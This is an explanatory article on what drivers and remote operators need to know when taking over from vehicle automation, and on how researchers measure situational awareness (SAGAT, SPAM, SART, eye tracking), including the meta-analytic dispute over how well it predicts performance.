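# Situational awareness when a human takes over a robotic system

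## What does a person need to know when taking over a robotic system?

Situational awareness means perceiving what matters in one's surroundings, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Researchers first studied it in military pilots and air traffic controllers, who must take in a lot quickly and act on where things are about to be. They have since studied it in drivers, medical teams and industrial plant operators. Many papers call it "situation awareness". AI researchers also use the term for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which is a separate subject.

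In a takeover, control or a decision passes from a machine to a person. A car that has driven itself for forty minutes comes to roadworks, and its driver has to steer. A driverless taxi stops in front of a workman waving his arm, and someone in an office has to decide whether it should go. Neither person has been following the scene, and both may face a safety-critical decision, one that can injure or kill someone if it is wrong or late.

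The cases that reach a person are rarely easy, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in her 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates her argument that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, often without adequate support. More depends on the operator as the control system becomes more advanced.

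### The control loop and three ways into it

A person or automated system that drives a car, flies an aircraft or runs a plant repeats a loop of sensing the surroundings, deciding what to do and acting. Each action changes the surroundings, and the loop starts again. When automation does all of this, a person who neither controls the system nor follows what it does is out of the loop, and taking over brings them back into it.

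Most research concerns takeovers by a person inside the vehicle, such as a driver or pilot. After taking the controls, that person senses, decides and acts directly, using sight, hearing and the feel of the vehicle.

In remote driving, the person also takes over the whole driving task, but from a distance. The operator steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link and sees the road through cameras. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, expect remote driving to be used when, for example, a vehicle's automation has failed completely.

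In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself and a person supplies only information or advice. Mutzenich and colleagues give the example of a contractor directing traffic by hand at a construction site, whose signals a person can easily understand but an automated vehicle may not. The person helps decide what the vehicle should do, and the vehicle carries out the decision.

Remote assistants and remote drivers need to know different things. An assistant who confirms that a contractor is waving the vehicle through a site has to understand what the wave meant and whom it was for, but has little use for the vehicle's exact distance from the kerb, which a remote driver needs continuously. The assistant must also know whether the vehicle will respond to a "yes" by driving on through the site or by creeping forward and stopping again at the next ambiguous situation.

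### Conditional automation and the takeover request

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its J3016 standard. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. The car helps with steering or speed at Level 1 and with both at once at Level 2, but the driver watches the road at both levels. Level 3 is conditional automation, where the car drives itself and the person may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car drives itself within set conditions, such as one mapped city, and gets itself to safety when something goes wrong. A Level 5 car would do the same everywhere.

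Only Level 3 lets the driver look away and still relies on the driver to take over. A Level 2 driver may also have to take over, without any signal, but should have been watching the road. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has to take over, and the people who step in mostly do so remotely.

A Level 3 car signals the driver to take back control with a takeover request, known in regulations as a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is whatever it can do by itself to reach a safer state, such as slowing to a stop.

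In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener distinguish between scheduled takeovers, imminent takeovers and takeovers the driver starts. A car that automates only motorway driving hands over control each time it leaves the motorway, and its software can plan for that well ahead. An imminent takeover happens when the automation encounters something it cannot handle, such as faded lane markings.

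They also break the process into phases. After any preparation, the driver notices the signal and then puts the other activity aside, both mentally and physically. A driver who is eating, or has turned the seat round, may be unable to take in the road at all until that is done. The driver reaches what they call the sufficient handover as soon as he or she is physically able to drive. The full handover comes later, when the driver has full situational awareness.

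Most studies report takeover time, the time from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control input. This measure does not show whether the person understands the situation, and it leaves out the period afterward when they are steering a vehicle without yet understanding its surroundings.

### Perception, comprehension and projection

Most of this research uses a definition of situational awareness published in 1988 by Mica Endsley, an American researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1995 she built it into a model of decision-making, which Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, rank as by far the most popular in the field. The definition has three levels. Perception is noticing "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space". Comprehension is understanding what those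 elements mean for the person's goals. Projection is anticipating their state in the near future. Papers often number these levels 1 to 3, which can be confusing in driving research, where "Level 3" is also the name of conditional automation.

Suppose a driver is reading a phone on a motorway while the car drives itself at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Roadworks close the lane 240 metres ahead, and the car cannot change lanes by itself, so it issues a takeover request. The time budget, which is the time between the request and the moment the machine can no longer handle the situation, is 240 divided by 30, or eight seconds. In the open lane alongside, another car is 40 metres behind and travelling at 36 metres per second (about 130 km/h). These figures are invented but not unusual.

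At the perception stage, the driver looks up and sees an arrow sign and a row of cones. If they also check the mirror, they see the other car. If they look only ahead, they miss the car and can't tell that they have missed it.

*Comprehension* means understanding that the cones mark the end of the lane, so the driver can't carry on as before, and that the car in the mirror is near the space the driver would move into and is gaining. Seeing that the car is gaining probably takes more than a glance, because one brief look shows its position but little about its speed.

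*Projection.* The other car gains six metres every second and will draw level in just under seven seconds. A driver who noticed the car but not its speed, and who changes lanes five seconds after the request, pulls out ten metres in front of it. If the driver instead starts to brake after two seconds and slows to 21 metres per second over the next three, the faster car is 20 metres ahead about six seconds after the request. The driver then has 80 metres of the closing lane left, or nearly four seconds at the new speed, to move over behind it.

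Mutzenich and colleagues prefer the word "prediction" to "projection" because drivers judge from experience what seems likely to happen rather than calculating it, whereas the military pilots in Endsley's original research were used to interpreting data from many instruments. The three levels of perception, comprehension and projection are also less sequential than their numbering suggests. For *When is more actually better?*, de Zwart, Jansen and colleagues interviewed five specialists in October 2023, including Endsley. Another of the five, Joost de Winter of Delft University of Technology, told them that there is little statistical evidence that the levels are distinct. The paper also mentions a study of train operators who scored remarkably low on perception questions but much better on comprehension and projection, apparently because they had used information they could not afterwards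 report. So a person can sometimes anticipate correctly without being able to list what they saw, and it would be a mistake to assume that a driver completes the levels in order.

Endsley's model also treats decision-making as a separate, later stage that draws on situational awareness. A driver can understand the roadworks perfectly and still choose to race the other car to the gap.

### Knowing the machine as well as the road

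A driver in an ordinary car knows what the car is doing because the driver is controlling it. A driver who is taking over lacks this knowledge too, and what the car is doing is as much a part of the situation as the cones are.

Part of what the driver needs to know is what the car is doing now, including whether it is still steering and whether it is already braking for the roadworks. Mark Young of the University of Southampton, another of the five specialists, noted that even with adaptive cruise control, which only manages speed and distance, the driver has to know which part of the driving the vehicle controls and what it might do next.

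The person also needs to know why the system is asking them to take over, because the reason determines where they should look. When a lane is closed, a driver needs to look at the cones and the mirror. If a sensor has failed, the road may be clear but the displays may be wrong. A driver who hears the same chime in both cases has to work out which problem it is. The crew of Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, faced a similar problem. The autopilot disconnected after the cockpit systems lost valid airspeed readings. According to Stanton and colleagues, the crew did not know why it had disconnected, which flight parameters had led to that, or what control inputs would improve the situation.

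The person also needs to know what the machine will stop doing, and when. In most of the studies that Wintersberger and colleagues surveyed, the automation released control all at once. They point out that it could also do so gradually or after a delay, and that steering and speed could follow different schedules. On the motorway, if the driver's first touch of the wheel also switches off automatic braking, and the driver assumes it does not, the car reaches the cones faster than the driver expects.

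A person who never learned how the machine works cannot gain any of this knowledge by looking up at the right moment. Hollnagel and Dekker give the extreme case of the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Software on board could push the nose down, but nobody had told the pilots or their airlines that it existed, and the pilots could not have learned this by watching their instruments more closely.

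### Adequate for which decision?

Drivers may never achieve the ideal that Wintersberger and colleagues describe, a full handover with complete situational awareness. Cheryl Bolstad of Sandia National Laboratories told de Zwart and colleagues that she had never seen a participant with a perfect score. A perfect score also may not describe a good driver. Stanton and colleagues point to evidence that better mental representations are more economical, with experts holding less detail about the scene at a higher level of abstraction.

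How much a person needs to know depends on what they are about to do. Endsley gives the example of a car swerving in front of you. You need to know what is in the left lane if you plan to swerve left, but not if you plan to brake, though de Zwart and colleagues add that braking gives you more reason to know what is behind you. Similarly, the driver at the roadworks needs to know the position and speed of the car in the next lane to change lanes at once. If they slow down first, they need to know that nobody is close behind in their own lane. A person can therefore be ready for one decision several seconds before being ready for another.

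A plain count of known facts misses this. Young put the difficulty as a question: if you answer seven questions out of ten correctly, are you 70 per cent aware? De Zwart and colleagues push it further. A driver who is aware of 90 per cent of the information but overlooks the one vehicle on a collision course may be in great danger, and a driver who has missed 90 per cent of it but is watching that vehicle may avoid the crash. They propose weighting each item by its relevance to safety, and suggest several things the weight might reflect:

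- how soon the item could cause a crash, for instance the time left before a collision at current speeds;
- how fast and how often it changes, which usually puts other road users above fixed features of the road;
- the decision the driver has made, since a plan to swerve raises the weight of everything in the lane beside;
- whether the item calls for comprehension or projection, which most of the specialists thought more telling than perception alone.

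The weights would have to change with the situation, sometimes from one second to the next, and nobody has yet settled how to set them. A weighted average also seems unlikely to be the right form, because it lets knowledge of many minor things make up for missing a vehicle on a collision course. For some decisions, a few facts are necessary, and a person who lacks them is not ready, whatever their total score.

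Endsley also points out that people do not always know in advance which reaction they will need, and that they must already know a little about everything to work out what matters most. A driver, for example, needs some idea of what is behind before sensibly deciding to brake and ignore the next lane. She therefore rejects any threshold for "safe" awareness below 100 per cent and thinks designers should maximise awareness instead. Most of the other specialists thought a threshold was possible in theory but very hard to set in practice. Endsley's position is reasonable for ordinary driving, but it helps less when a person has eight seconds to take over, because they cannot learn everything in that time and the order in which they learn things matters.

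De Zwart and colleagues also warn against choosing the weights in hindsight. After a crash, everyone can see which car mattered, but the driver had to keep track of all of them. A fair standard uses only what the driver could have known at the time.

### The dispute over the concept

The problem of hindsight is one reason some researchers distrust the concept of situational awareness. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted it as a description of something that happens between people and machines but objected to its use as a cause. Using it as a cause easily leads to circular reasoning. For example, an investigator finds that a driver steered into an occupied lane, concludes that the driver had lost situational awareness, and then uses that loss to explain the steering. Flach called this kind of explanation a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that would get in the way of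 research.

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) extended the criticism to a family of popular concepts. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of people to relax when automation works well. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, as a scientist would. They also argued that no observation can refute these concepts and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They recommended putting less weight on inferred states of mind and studying the characteristics of human performance.

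Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concept of situational awareness. They argued that researchers can measure it separately from attention, memory and performance, and can test those measures by whether they predict how well people perform. Endsley reviewed the criticisms of her model in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) and attributed them to misreadings of it.

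Neville Stanton and his co-authors object to the assumption that awareness sits in one person's head. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* sets out three views, which locate awareness in the mind, in the displays and objects that people use, or in the whole system of people and devices. They favour the third view, which treats situational awareness as knowledge that the whole system uses for a task, some of it held by people and some captured in instruments. In their later review, Stanton and colleagues are more accommodating and recommend choosing the model to suit the problem.

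In the system view, a poor takeover can be a fault in what the car displayed, which the individual view would miss by blaming the driver's attention. On the motorway, the car's rear sensors may well have measured the approaching car's speed to within a few kilometres per hour, but the takeover gave the driver the decision without passing on that measurement. Yet once the automation disengages, one person has to choose between braking and swerving, and the choice will depend on what that person knows. Endsley's definition fits that moment better, which is a good reason to keep it here.

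Flach's warning about circular reasoning still applies, and Young makes a similar complaint about crash investigations, where saying that a driver "lost" situational awareness is easy but explains little. Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring what a person knows before the outcome occurs. If drivers who don't know about the car behind them then pull out in front of it more often than drivers who do, the concept has yielded a correct prediction that could have been wrong.

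## How is situational awareness measured?

To measure what a person knew before acting, a researcher needs a standard to compare it with. Charles Billings of Ohio State University described three levels of awareness in his commentary for the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly, which would require hindsight. Attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could reach with the information available, and actual awareness is what the person has. A driver who never checks the mirror falls short of attainable awareness. If a remote driver's cameras do not cover the next lane, the design is at fault, because the driver could not see that lane by looking harder.

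Billings shared Flach's doubts about the concept and warned that nobody can measure an abstraction. But he thought researchers could measure how people gather information and what they then know about particular features of the situation. Asking people is the most direct way to find out what they know.

### Stopping the task to ask

Endsley (1988), in *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)*, described a test for use in simulators. The researcher breaks the person's goals down into decisions and the facts needed to make them, then writes questions about those facts. During a run, the simulation freezes without warning and the screens go blank. The person answers the questions from memory, and the run continues. The researcher scores each answer against what was true in the simulation when it froze, or against the judgement of experts who had full information.

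*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews in the journal *Human Factors*, sets out the recommended procedure. Each run should have at least two or three freezes at random times, with none in the first three minutes and three to six minutes between them. A freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions covering perception, comprehension and projection. Participants need three to five practice runs. Researchers should keep the scores for the three levels separate.

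This procedure is poorly suited to a takeover because a takeover happens once and lasts seconds. Schwindt, von Graevenitz and Abendroth (2023) adapted SAGAT for takeovers in *Situational Awareness in the Context of Automated Driving*. Their 32 drivers read on a phone or tablet for about ten minutes while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway. A takeover request then sounded, and a countdown appeared in the driver's view of the road. Just before the countdown ended, the simulation froze and the drivers answered 21 questions. In the roadworks scenario, they answered an average of 45.8 per cent correctly.

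Many of the questions hardly mattered to a safe takeover. Earlier studies had asked drivers about things like the number of workers at the site and the distance to the next exit. Schwindt and her co-authors had therefore asked 78 people online to rate how relevant each item was to a safe takeover, and used the ratings to weight the score. Drivers answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly in both the high- and medium-relevance groups, but only 14 per cent in the low group. The weighted score was 55.8 per cent. Drivers seem to have looked first at what mattered, and the unweighted score understated how well informed they were.

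This is a simple version of the weighting that de Zwart and colleagues propose, with weights that stay the same whatever the driver decides to do. Neither total correlated with how well drivers took over. The study departed from the standard procedure by using a single freeze in each scenario, asking more questions than recommended and adding all three levels together, so its result is weak evidence of how well SAGAT can work.

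### Three questions for a motorway takeover

The motorway example from the previous section shows how the scoring works. Suppose the simulation freezes four seconds after the takeover request, before the driver has touched the controls. The roadworks are now 120 metres away. The faster car in the open lane was 40 metres behind at the time of the request and gains six metres every second, so it is now 16 metres behind. The researcher asks one question per level, and a fictional driver answers.

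| Level | Question | True answer | Driver's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is the nearest vehicle in the open lane ahead of you or behind you, or is the lane empty? | Behind | Behind | 1 |
| Comprehension | Is that vehicle gaining on you, keeping its distance or dropping back? | Gaining | Keeping its distance | 0 |
| Projection | If neither of you changes speed, will it be behind, alongside or ahead in three seconds? | Alongside | Behind | 0 |

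This driver's total is one out of three. The driver saw the other car but did not realise that it was gaining, so expected it to stay behind and might well pull out in front of it a second later. Another driver could get the same total by answering only the last question correctly, so the total is less informative than the separate scores.

With three options per question, someone who saw nothing would still guess a third of the answers correctly on average. Because one person's answers are weak evidence, researchers compare groups. For example, they might check whether 20 drivers whose car displays approaching traffic answer the second question correctly more often than 20 drivers whose car does not.

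The wording is also flawed, because the second question tells a driver who thought the lane was empty that there was a vehicle in it. Nadine Sarter and David Woods raised this objection to SAGAT in 1995, arguing that questions can prompt people to recall things and change how relevant those things seem. A researcher could fix this set by collecting each answer before showing the next question. It is harder to keep the questions from influencing what the driver does when the simulation resumes, because being asked about the open lane gives the driver a reason to check it. Schwindt and her co-authors measured takeover performance after the freeze, so their questions may have helped some drivers.

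Because the screens are blank, SAGAT may also test memory. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) cites an experiment in which experienced drivers answered better than inexperienced ones when the screen went black, but not when the last image stayed visible. The experienced drivers may simply have remembered more. Or they may have already understood the scene, while the inexperienced drivers needed the picture in front of them to work it out, which is the difference SAGAT is supposed to detect.

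Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, defends the method against both criticisms. She found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, and none of the 11 studies that checked found that freezes harmed performance or added workload. But freezes could still change awareness without changing performance. SAGAT also misses knowledge that people use but can't report, which the train operators in the previous section apparently had.

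### Asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions the operator without freezing the task or blanking the displays. A signal indicates that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when ready. The researcher records whether the answer is right and how long it took, assuming that a person who knows the answer, or knows where to find it, will respond faster. The delay before the operator accepts the question can be used to measure workload.

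Knowing where to look therefore improves an operator's SPAM score but not their SAGAT score. An air traffic controller who reads altitudes off the screen instead of memorizing them may be working sensibly, and this does not lower their SPAM score.

However, answering questions adds work. Endsley found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of the 15 studies that examined these effects. She also argues that people put off questions until they are less busy, so the researcher never samples the moments when awareness is most likely to fail. Some people also give less accurate answers in order to respond faster. These problems would be serious in a takeover with an eight-second time budget. If the driver puts off a question about the mirror for five seconds, the situation will have changed by the time they answer. A driver who answers at once uses part of the time budget to do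 so, and may have checked the mirror only because of the question.

Other real-time probes present the question as part of the task. For example, an actor playing a colleague might radio a remote assistant to ask what the van in front is doing. This feels more natural, but it still directs the assistant's attention to the van.

### Asking people to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks no factual questions. After the run, people rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood what was happening. In its shortest form, SART has one seven-point scale for each, and the score is

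awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

Suppose the driver in the table pulls out and avoids a crash because the driver behind brakes in time. The first driver rates understanding at 6, demand at 3 and supply at 5, which gives 6 − (3 − 5) = 8 on a scale from −5 to 13. That score is fairly high, although the driver answered only one of the three questions correctly. The ratings are honest, but people who don't know that a car is gaining on them can't count it among the things they missed.

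The formula also includes workload, so a rise in demand lowers the score even if the person knows as much as before. Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation, and Endsley concluded that self-ratings measure confidence. Ratings collected afterwards are also less reliable because people forget details and judge their awareness by how things turned out.

Confidence is still worth measuring. Linkov and Vanžura cite Endsley's warning that low awareness combined with high confidence may be especially dangerous, and a researcher can detect that combination only by measuring both. A driver who has lost track of the traffic has a reason to slow down only if he or she realizes it.

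### Watching the eyes

Eye trackers record where a person looks, how often and for how long, without the person having to answer questions. They record continuously, so a researcher can see that a driver looked at the cones after one second and at the mirror after three. With SAGAT, the researcher would have to freeze the simulation separately at each of those moments.

But people can look at something without taking it in. A driver may look at the mirror for half a second while still thinking about a text message. Even an attentive glance shows only that the driver had a chance to perceive a car behind, not that the driver realised it was gaining.

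*Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, compared physiological recordings with direct measures of awareness across many studies. Awareness was positively associated with how often and how long people looked at things, but not with blink rate or pupil dilation. The link was unreliable, however. Of ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant alongside eye tracking, only four found a significant correlation with at least one gaze measure.

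Frequent glances can also be a sign of either better or worse awareness. In *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, Zhou, Luo and Kaner (2025) tested three displays with 18 young drivers in a simulator. Drivers looked most often at the display that showed surrounding traffic in the most detail, and the researchers took this as a sign of worse awareness, presumably because the display was hard to read or drew attention from the road. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, more looking was generally associated with better awareness. Either interpretation can be right, depending on whether the person is looking at a hazard or a confusing screen, but researchers have to decide which applies before seeing the data.

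Eye trackers also have practical problems. Changing light interferes with them, they need to be adjusted for each person, and they work less well for people who wear glasses.

### Judging from behaviour

An expert observer can rate a person's awareness from what the person does and says. This is most common in medicine, where a team talks while it works and an observer can hear, for example, whether the anaesthetist has noticed that blood pressure is falling. But raters often agree less about awareness than about skills such as communication, probably because they cannot see awareness directly. A driver alone in a car gives an observer even less to rate, perhaps a turn of the head and a movement of the foot. Linkov and Vanžura think the method suits remote drivers better, since they sit at a fixed desk where an observer can watch them without getting in the way.

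Researchers also infer awareness from performance. One team that Linkov and Vanžura describe judged the awareness of people steering a rescue robot by counting the robot's collisions and timing how long they spent adjusting the camera. Driving studies also count collisions, or measure braking and takeover time. Such data are objective and easy to collect, but they don't measure awareness itself. The driver who pulled out in front of the faster car had a good outcome by luck, and a driver who fully understood the situation might still crash for lack of grip or time. Inferring awareness from performance can also lead to the circular reasoning that Flach warned about.

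Takeover time is particularly hard to interpret. In the roadworks scenario, Schwindt and her co-authors found that drivers who knew there was a vehicle behind them tended to take over earlier. Those who knew which lanes were closed tended to take over later, as did those who knew whether they had to change lanes. The researchers suggest that this last group let the car keep driving because they knew they faced no complicated manoeuvre. With 32 drivers and many comparisons, some of these patterns may be due to chance, but they are still a good reason not to treat a quick takeover as evidence that the driver understood the road.

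### How strong is the evidence for SAGAT?

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis covered 243 studies and is the main evidence for preferring SAGAT. It compares the methods mainly by *sensitivity*, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference the researchers had reason to expect, for example between two displays or between novices and experts. She reports 94 per cent for SAGAT, 73 per cent for real-time probes and 64 per cent for SPAM. She found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well.

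The 94 per cent comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with freezes during the run, enough participants and separate analysis of levels or questions. Across all 152 studies for which she calculated SAGAT's sensitivity, the figure was 85.5 per cent, still about 20 points above SPAM's 64 per cent. This is probably the fairer comparison, unless the SPAM studies were selected in a similar way.

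In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticized how Endsley had combined results in her paper, which had already appeared online. They focused on her claim that the measures predict performance. Endsley gave a study the full score if at least one correlation between awareness and performance was statistically significant, so a study with one significant result out of ten scored the same as a study with ten out of ten.

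They calculated the effect of this on a typical study, with 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each test has a 41 per cent chance of reaching significance. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the three reaches significance is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 per cent. Running more tests raises this chance towards 100 per cent but doesn't improve the measure.

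Endsley then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. With 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to pass even the looser of her two thresholds, so a study of that size could not contribute a lower one. Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed 38 of the papers she had used and included all 241 correlations reported in detail. The average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, so by their calculation her figure was 56 per cent too high. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers tested another 139 correlations without reporting their values.

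They did not recalculate sensitivity, but they point out that Endsley also counted a study as sensitive if it found at least one significant difference. If so, the 94 per cent may be inflated, because analysing SAGAT question by question, as the procedure recommends, gives each study more chances to find one. Ten independent questions, each tested at the usual 5 per cent level, would produce at least one significant difference in 40 per cent of studies even if the displays made no difference. This may explain some of SAGAT's lead over SPAM and some of the rise from 85.5 to 94 per cent, but nobody seems to have worked out how much.

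Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) replied in a short commentary in *Human factors and ergonomics* on a wider dispute about the state of their profession. They object that Bakdash and colleagues ignored how particular aspects of awareness logically relate to particular aspects of performance. They also repeat that 89 per cent of studies found the objective measures predictive, with an average correlation of 0.46.

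The objection is partly fair. Knowing that a car is behind should affect how a driver changes lanes, but not how well the driver stays in the lane. But a researcher can write down which pairs should be related before looking at the results. Endsley's analysis instead used statistical significance to decide which pairs were relevant, and the reply contains no defense of that step. Bakdash and colleagues have the better argument on this point, and 0.46 should not be used as an estimate of how closely awareness and performance are linked. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a separate meta-analysis of 87 studies, also describes the link as moderate.

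### Thirty-eight tools, mostly untested

*Measuring Situation Awareness* covers a wider range of methods. It draws on 14 systematic reviews, which together included at least 477 studies, and identifies 38 tools. Researchers had used 26 of these with healthcare workers, nine with pilots and only six with drivers. For most of the tools, the reviews offered little evidence of validity (whether a tool measures what it is meant to) or reliability (whether it gives consistent results).

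SAGAT came out best, and the meta-review recommends it as current best practice. The meta-review acknowledges that the strongest evidence comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented the method, but her reviews summarise more than 200 studies by many different researchers, which makes this less of a concern. Researchers also often validate other tools against SAGAT or the three-level model behind it, so a tool that captures a different side of awareness can look poor simply because its results differ.

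There is surprisingly little evidence that SAGAT is reliable. One of the reviews looked for such evidence in five studies and found it in only two, where it was favourable but of low quality. Scoring is objective once the questions exist, but choosing them takes judgement, so much depends on who writes them. Many authors never publish their questions, which the meta-review asks them to do.

### What researchers can use on a real road

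SAGAT has the best evidence behind it, but it requires stopping the task, which is impossible in motorway traffic. Linkov and Vanžura also rule out asking drivers questions in real time on public roads, because the questions distract them. As a result, most direct evidence about what people know during a takeover comes from simulators, where mistakes are harmless, or from tasks that use short video clips. In one such task from Delft, people reconstruct the positions of the surrounding cars.

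Some researchers hope to replace the freeze with brain recordings. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025), Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, tested two techniques on people doing a complex task and monitoring automation. They recorded electrical activity through the scalp from 29 people and used light to track blood oxygen in the brain in 24. In three earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, electrical recordings correlated with people's scores on factual questions. The evidence is still limited, and the equipment is far from anything a commuter would wear.

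Other teams feed gaze and driving data to algorithms that estimate awareness in real time. The algorithms learn from examples in which awareness has already been measured, usually through simulator freezes or people's ratings of themselves. For measuring awareness on real roads, Linkov and Vanžura recommend eye tracking and observers' ratings. These methods can show that a driver looked in the mirror and then changed lanes, but not whether the driver knew how fast another car was approaching.

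## Do people who understand the situation better make better decisions?

Designers who give drivers clearer displays or earlier warnings usually assume that better-informed drivers will make better decisions. That assumption combines three claims: that awareness is necessary for good decisions, that it is sufficient for them, and that people who score higher on a measure of awareness tend to perform better. The third claim is only statistical, so it could be true even if the other two are false, just as tall people tend to be better at basketball although some short people play well and many tall people don't.

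### What 32 people did about a stationary car

In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) recorded both the knowledge and the decisions of 32 engineering students at Delft, aged 22 to 29, who watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway. The students imagined sitting in an automated car travelling in the middle lane at 100 km/h, with five or six other cars around it. Twelve clips, lasting 1 to 20 seconds, contained no hazard. In the other 16, lasting 1 to 9 seconds, the car ahead braked to a standstill, and the clip ended about 20 metres short of it, too close to stop. Depending on where the other cars were, the left lane, the right lane, both or neither offered a way out.

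After each clip, participants had five seconds to choose whether to steer left, steer right, only brake or not take over. They then rebuilt the scene in a top-down view, placing cars around their own and marking each as faster, slower or the same speed. Because the decision came first, rebuilding the scene could not influence it, which avoids one of the problems with SAGAT.

Awareness improved unevenly with viewing time. In the hazard clips, people placed the cars much more accurately after three seconds than after one, but no more accurately after nine than after three. Their judgement of speeds hardly improved between one and six seconds, but was clearly better at nine.

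The stationary car made little difference to awareness except in the one-second clips, where people placed the other cars less accurately when it was present. The reason may be that fewer people were checking the rear-view mirror. Eye tracking showed that at the end of those clips, only 10 per cent were looking in it when the stationary car was present, compared with 48 per cent when it was absent. Lu and colleagues compare this to "weapon focus", the tendency of crime witnesses to stare at a gun and miss the rest of the scene. In the longer clips, people looked in the mirror about half the time at around one second and less often after that, which suggests they got an overview first and then watched the road ahead.

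Without a hazard, accuracy in choosing a manoeuvre was poor after one second but about 95 per cent in clips of three to nine seconds. With a hazard, it was 75 to 80 per cent over the same range, and any improvement with viewing time was too small to distinguish from chance. People facing a hazard therefore knew more after nine seconds than after one but chose hardly any better. The extra knowledge could still be useful in other situations. Lu and colleagues point out that people probably couldn't see which lane the cars alongside would block until the end of each clip, so watching the earlier seconds gave them little help in deciding which way to go.

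The errors were also mostly cautious ones, as the counts for the hazard clips show.

| Free lane | Correct choice | Only braked, though a lane was free | Steered into an occupied lane | Saw no need to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 99 | 23 | 0 | 3 |
| Right | 90 | 27 | 4 | 5 |
| Both | 92 | 26 | – | 4 |
| Neither | 107 | – | 12 | 6 |

When at least one lane was free, 76 of the 92 wrong answers were to brake, which would have made the crash less severe but not prevented it. People chose to steer into an occupied lane in only 16 of all 498 answers.

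In a second part, participants could stop the clip as soon as they had decided what to do. They often stopped it before the danger was close, and they rated the hazard clips as less dangerous than before. Real drivers can also act early, so forcing participants to choose at the last second probably made the task harder than many takeovers. In other ways it was easier, since participants had no phone to put down and no car to control.

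### Correct without knowing, wrong despite knowing

When only the right lane was free, people steered right 90 times. In 31 per cent of those cases (about 28), they put no car close by on the left when they rebuilt the scene. They had chosen correctly, apparently without knowing that a car blocked the left lane. Some may have seen the car and forgotten it, or placed it too far away to count. Lu and colleagues also suggest that people under time pressure may decide by instinct, using information they cannot consciously recall.

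People can also choose correctly by luck or reflex. Someone who noticed only the stationary car and always steered right would have been correct in 8 of the 16 hazard clips. Someone who always braked would have been correct in the 4 clips where both lanes were occupied, without knowing anything about either lane.

A person can therefore make a correct decision without being aware of the situation, but that decision may not be trustworthy. The person who always steers right would have hit a car in the other eight clips. A decision is trustworthy if it would have changed had the road been different, which requires the person to take in the relevant facts, even if they cannot list them afterwards.

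The same clips include cases where awareness was not enough for a good decision. In four answers, the person steered left into the occupied lane, and in three of those the person then correctly placed a car there when rebuilding the scene. Three cases are very few, and these people may have worked out where the car was only during the rebuilding. The 27 answers in which the person chose to brake are better evidence. In 20 of them the person correctly placed a car on the left, and in about 22 the person correctly left the space on the right empty, so both sides must have been right in at least 15. These people knew, or could soon work out, that they could escape into the right lane, but still chose to brake into the car ahead. They may have been unsure of what they had seen.

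A good decision can fail if the person cannot carry it out, as when a footballer sees where a pass should go but misses it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* mentions a review of sports research in which SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, possibly because performance in sport depends so much on physical ability.

All of this is consistent with Endsley's theory, which holds that awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. Measuring how much more likely requires statistical analysis.

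### What a correlation of 0.26 means for one driver

In the largest test, Jonathan Bakdash of the US Army Research Laboratory and colleagues (2021) collected 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. By a common convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The overall average was 0.26, and the average for each measure was about medium or lower, so none of the ten was a strong predictor. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), found a similar average of 0.24 from 492 correlations in 38 papers.

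Suppose awareness and performance both follow a bell curve. With a correlation of *r*, the chance that a person with above-average awareness also performs above average is

½ + arcsin(*r*) / π.

With a correlation of *r* = 0.26 between awareness and performance, about 58 of 100 drivers with above-average awareness would perform above average, compared with about 42 of 100 drivers with below-average awareness.

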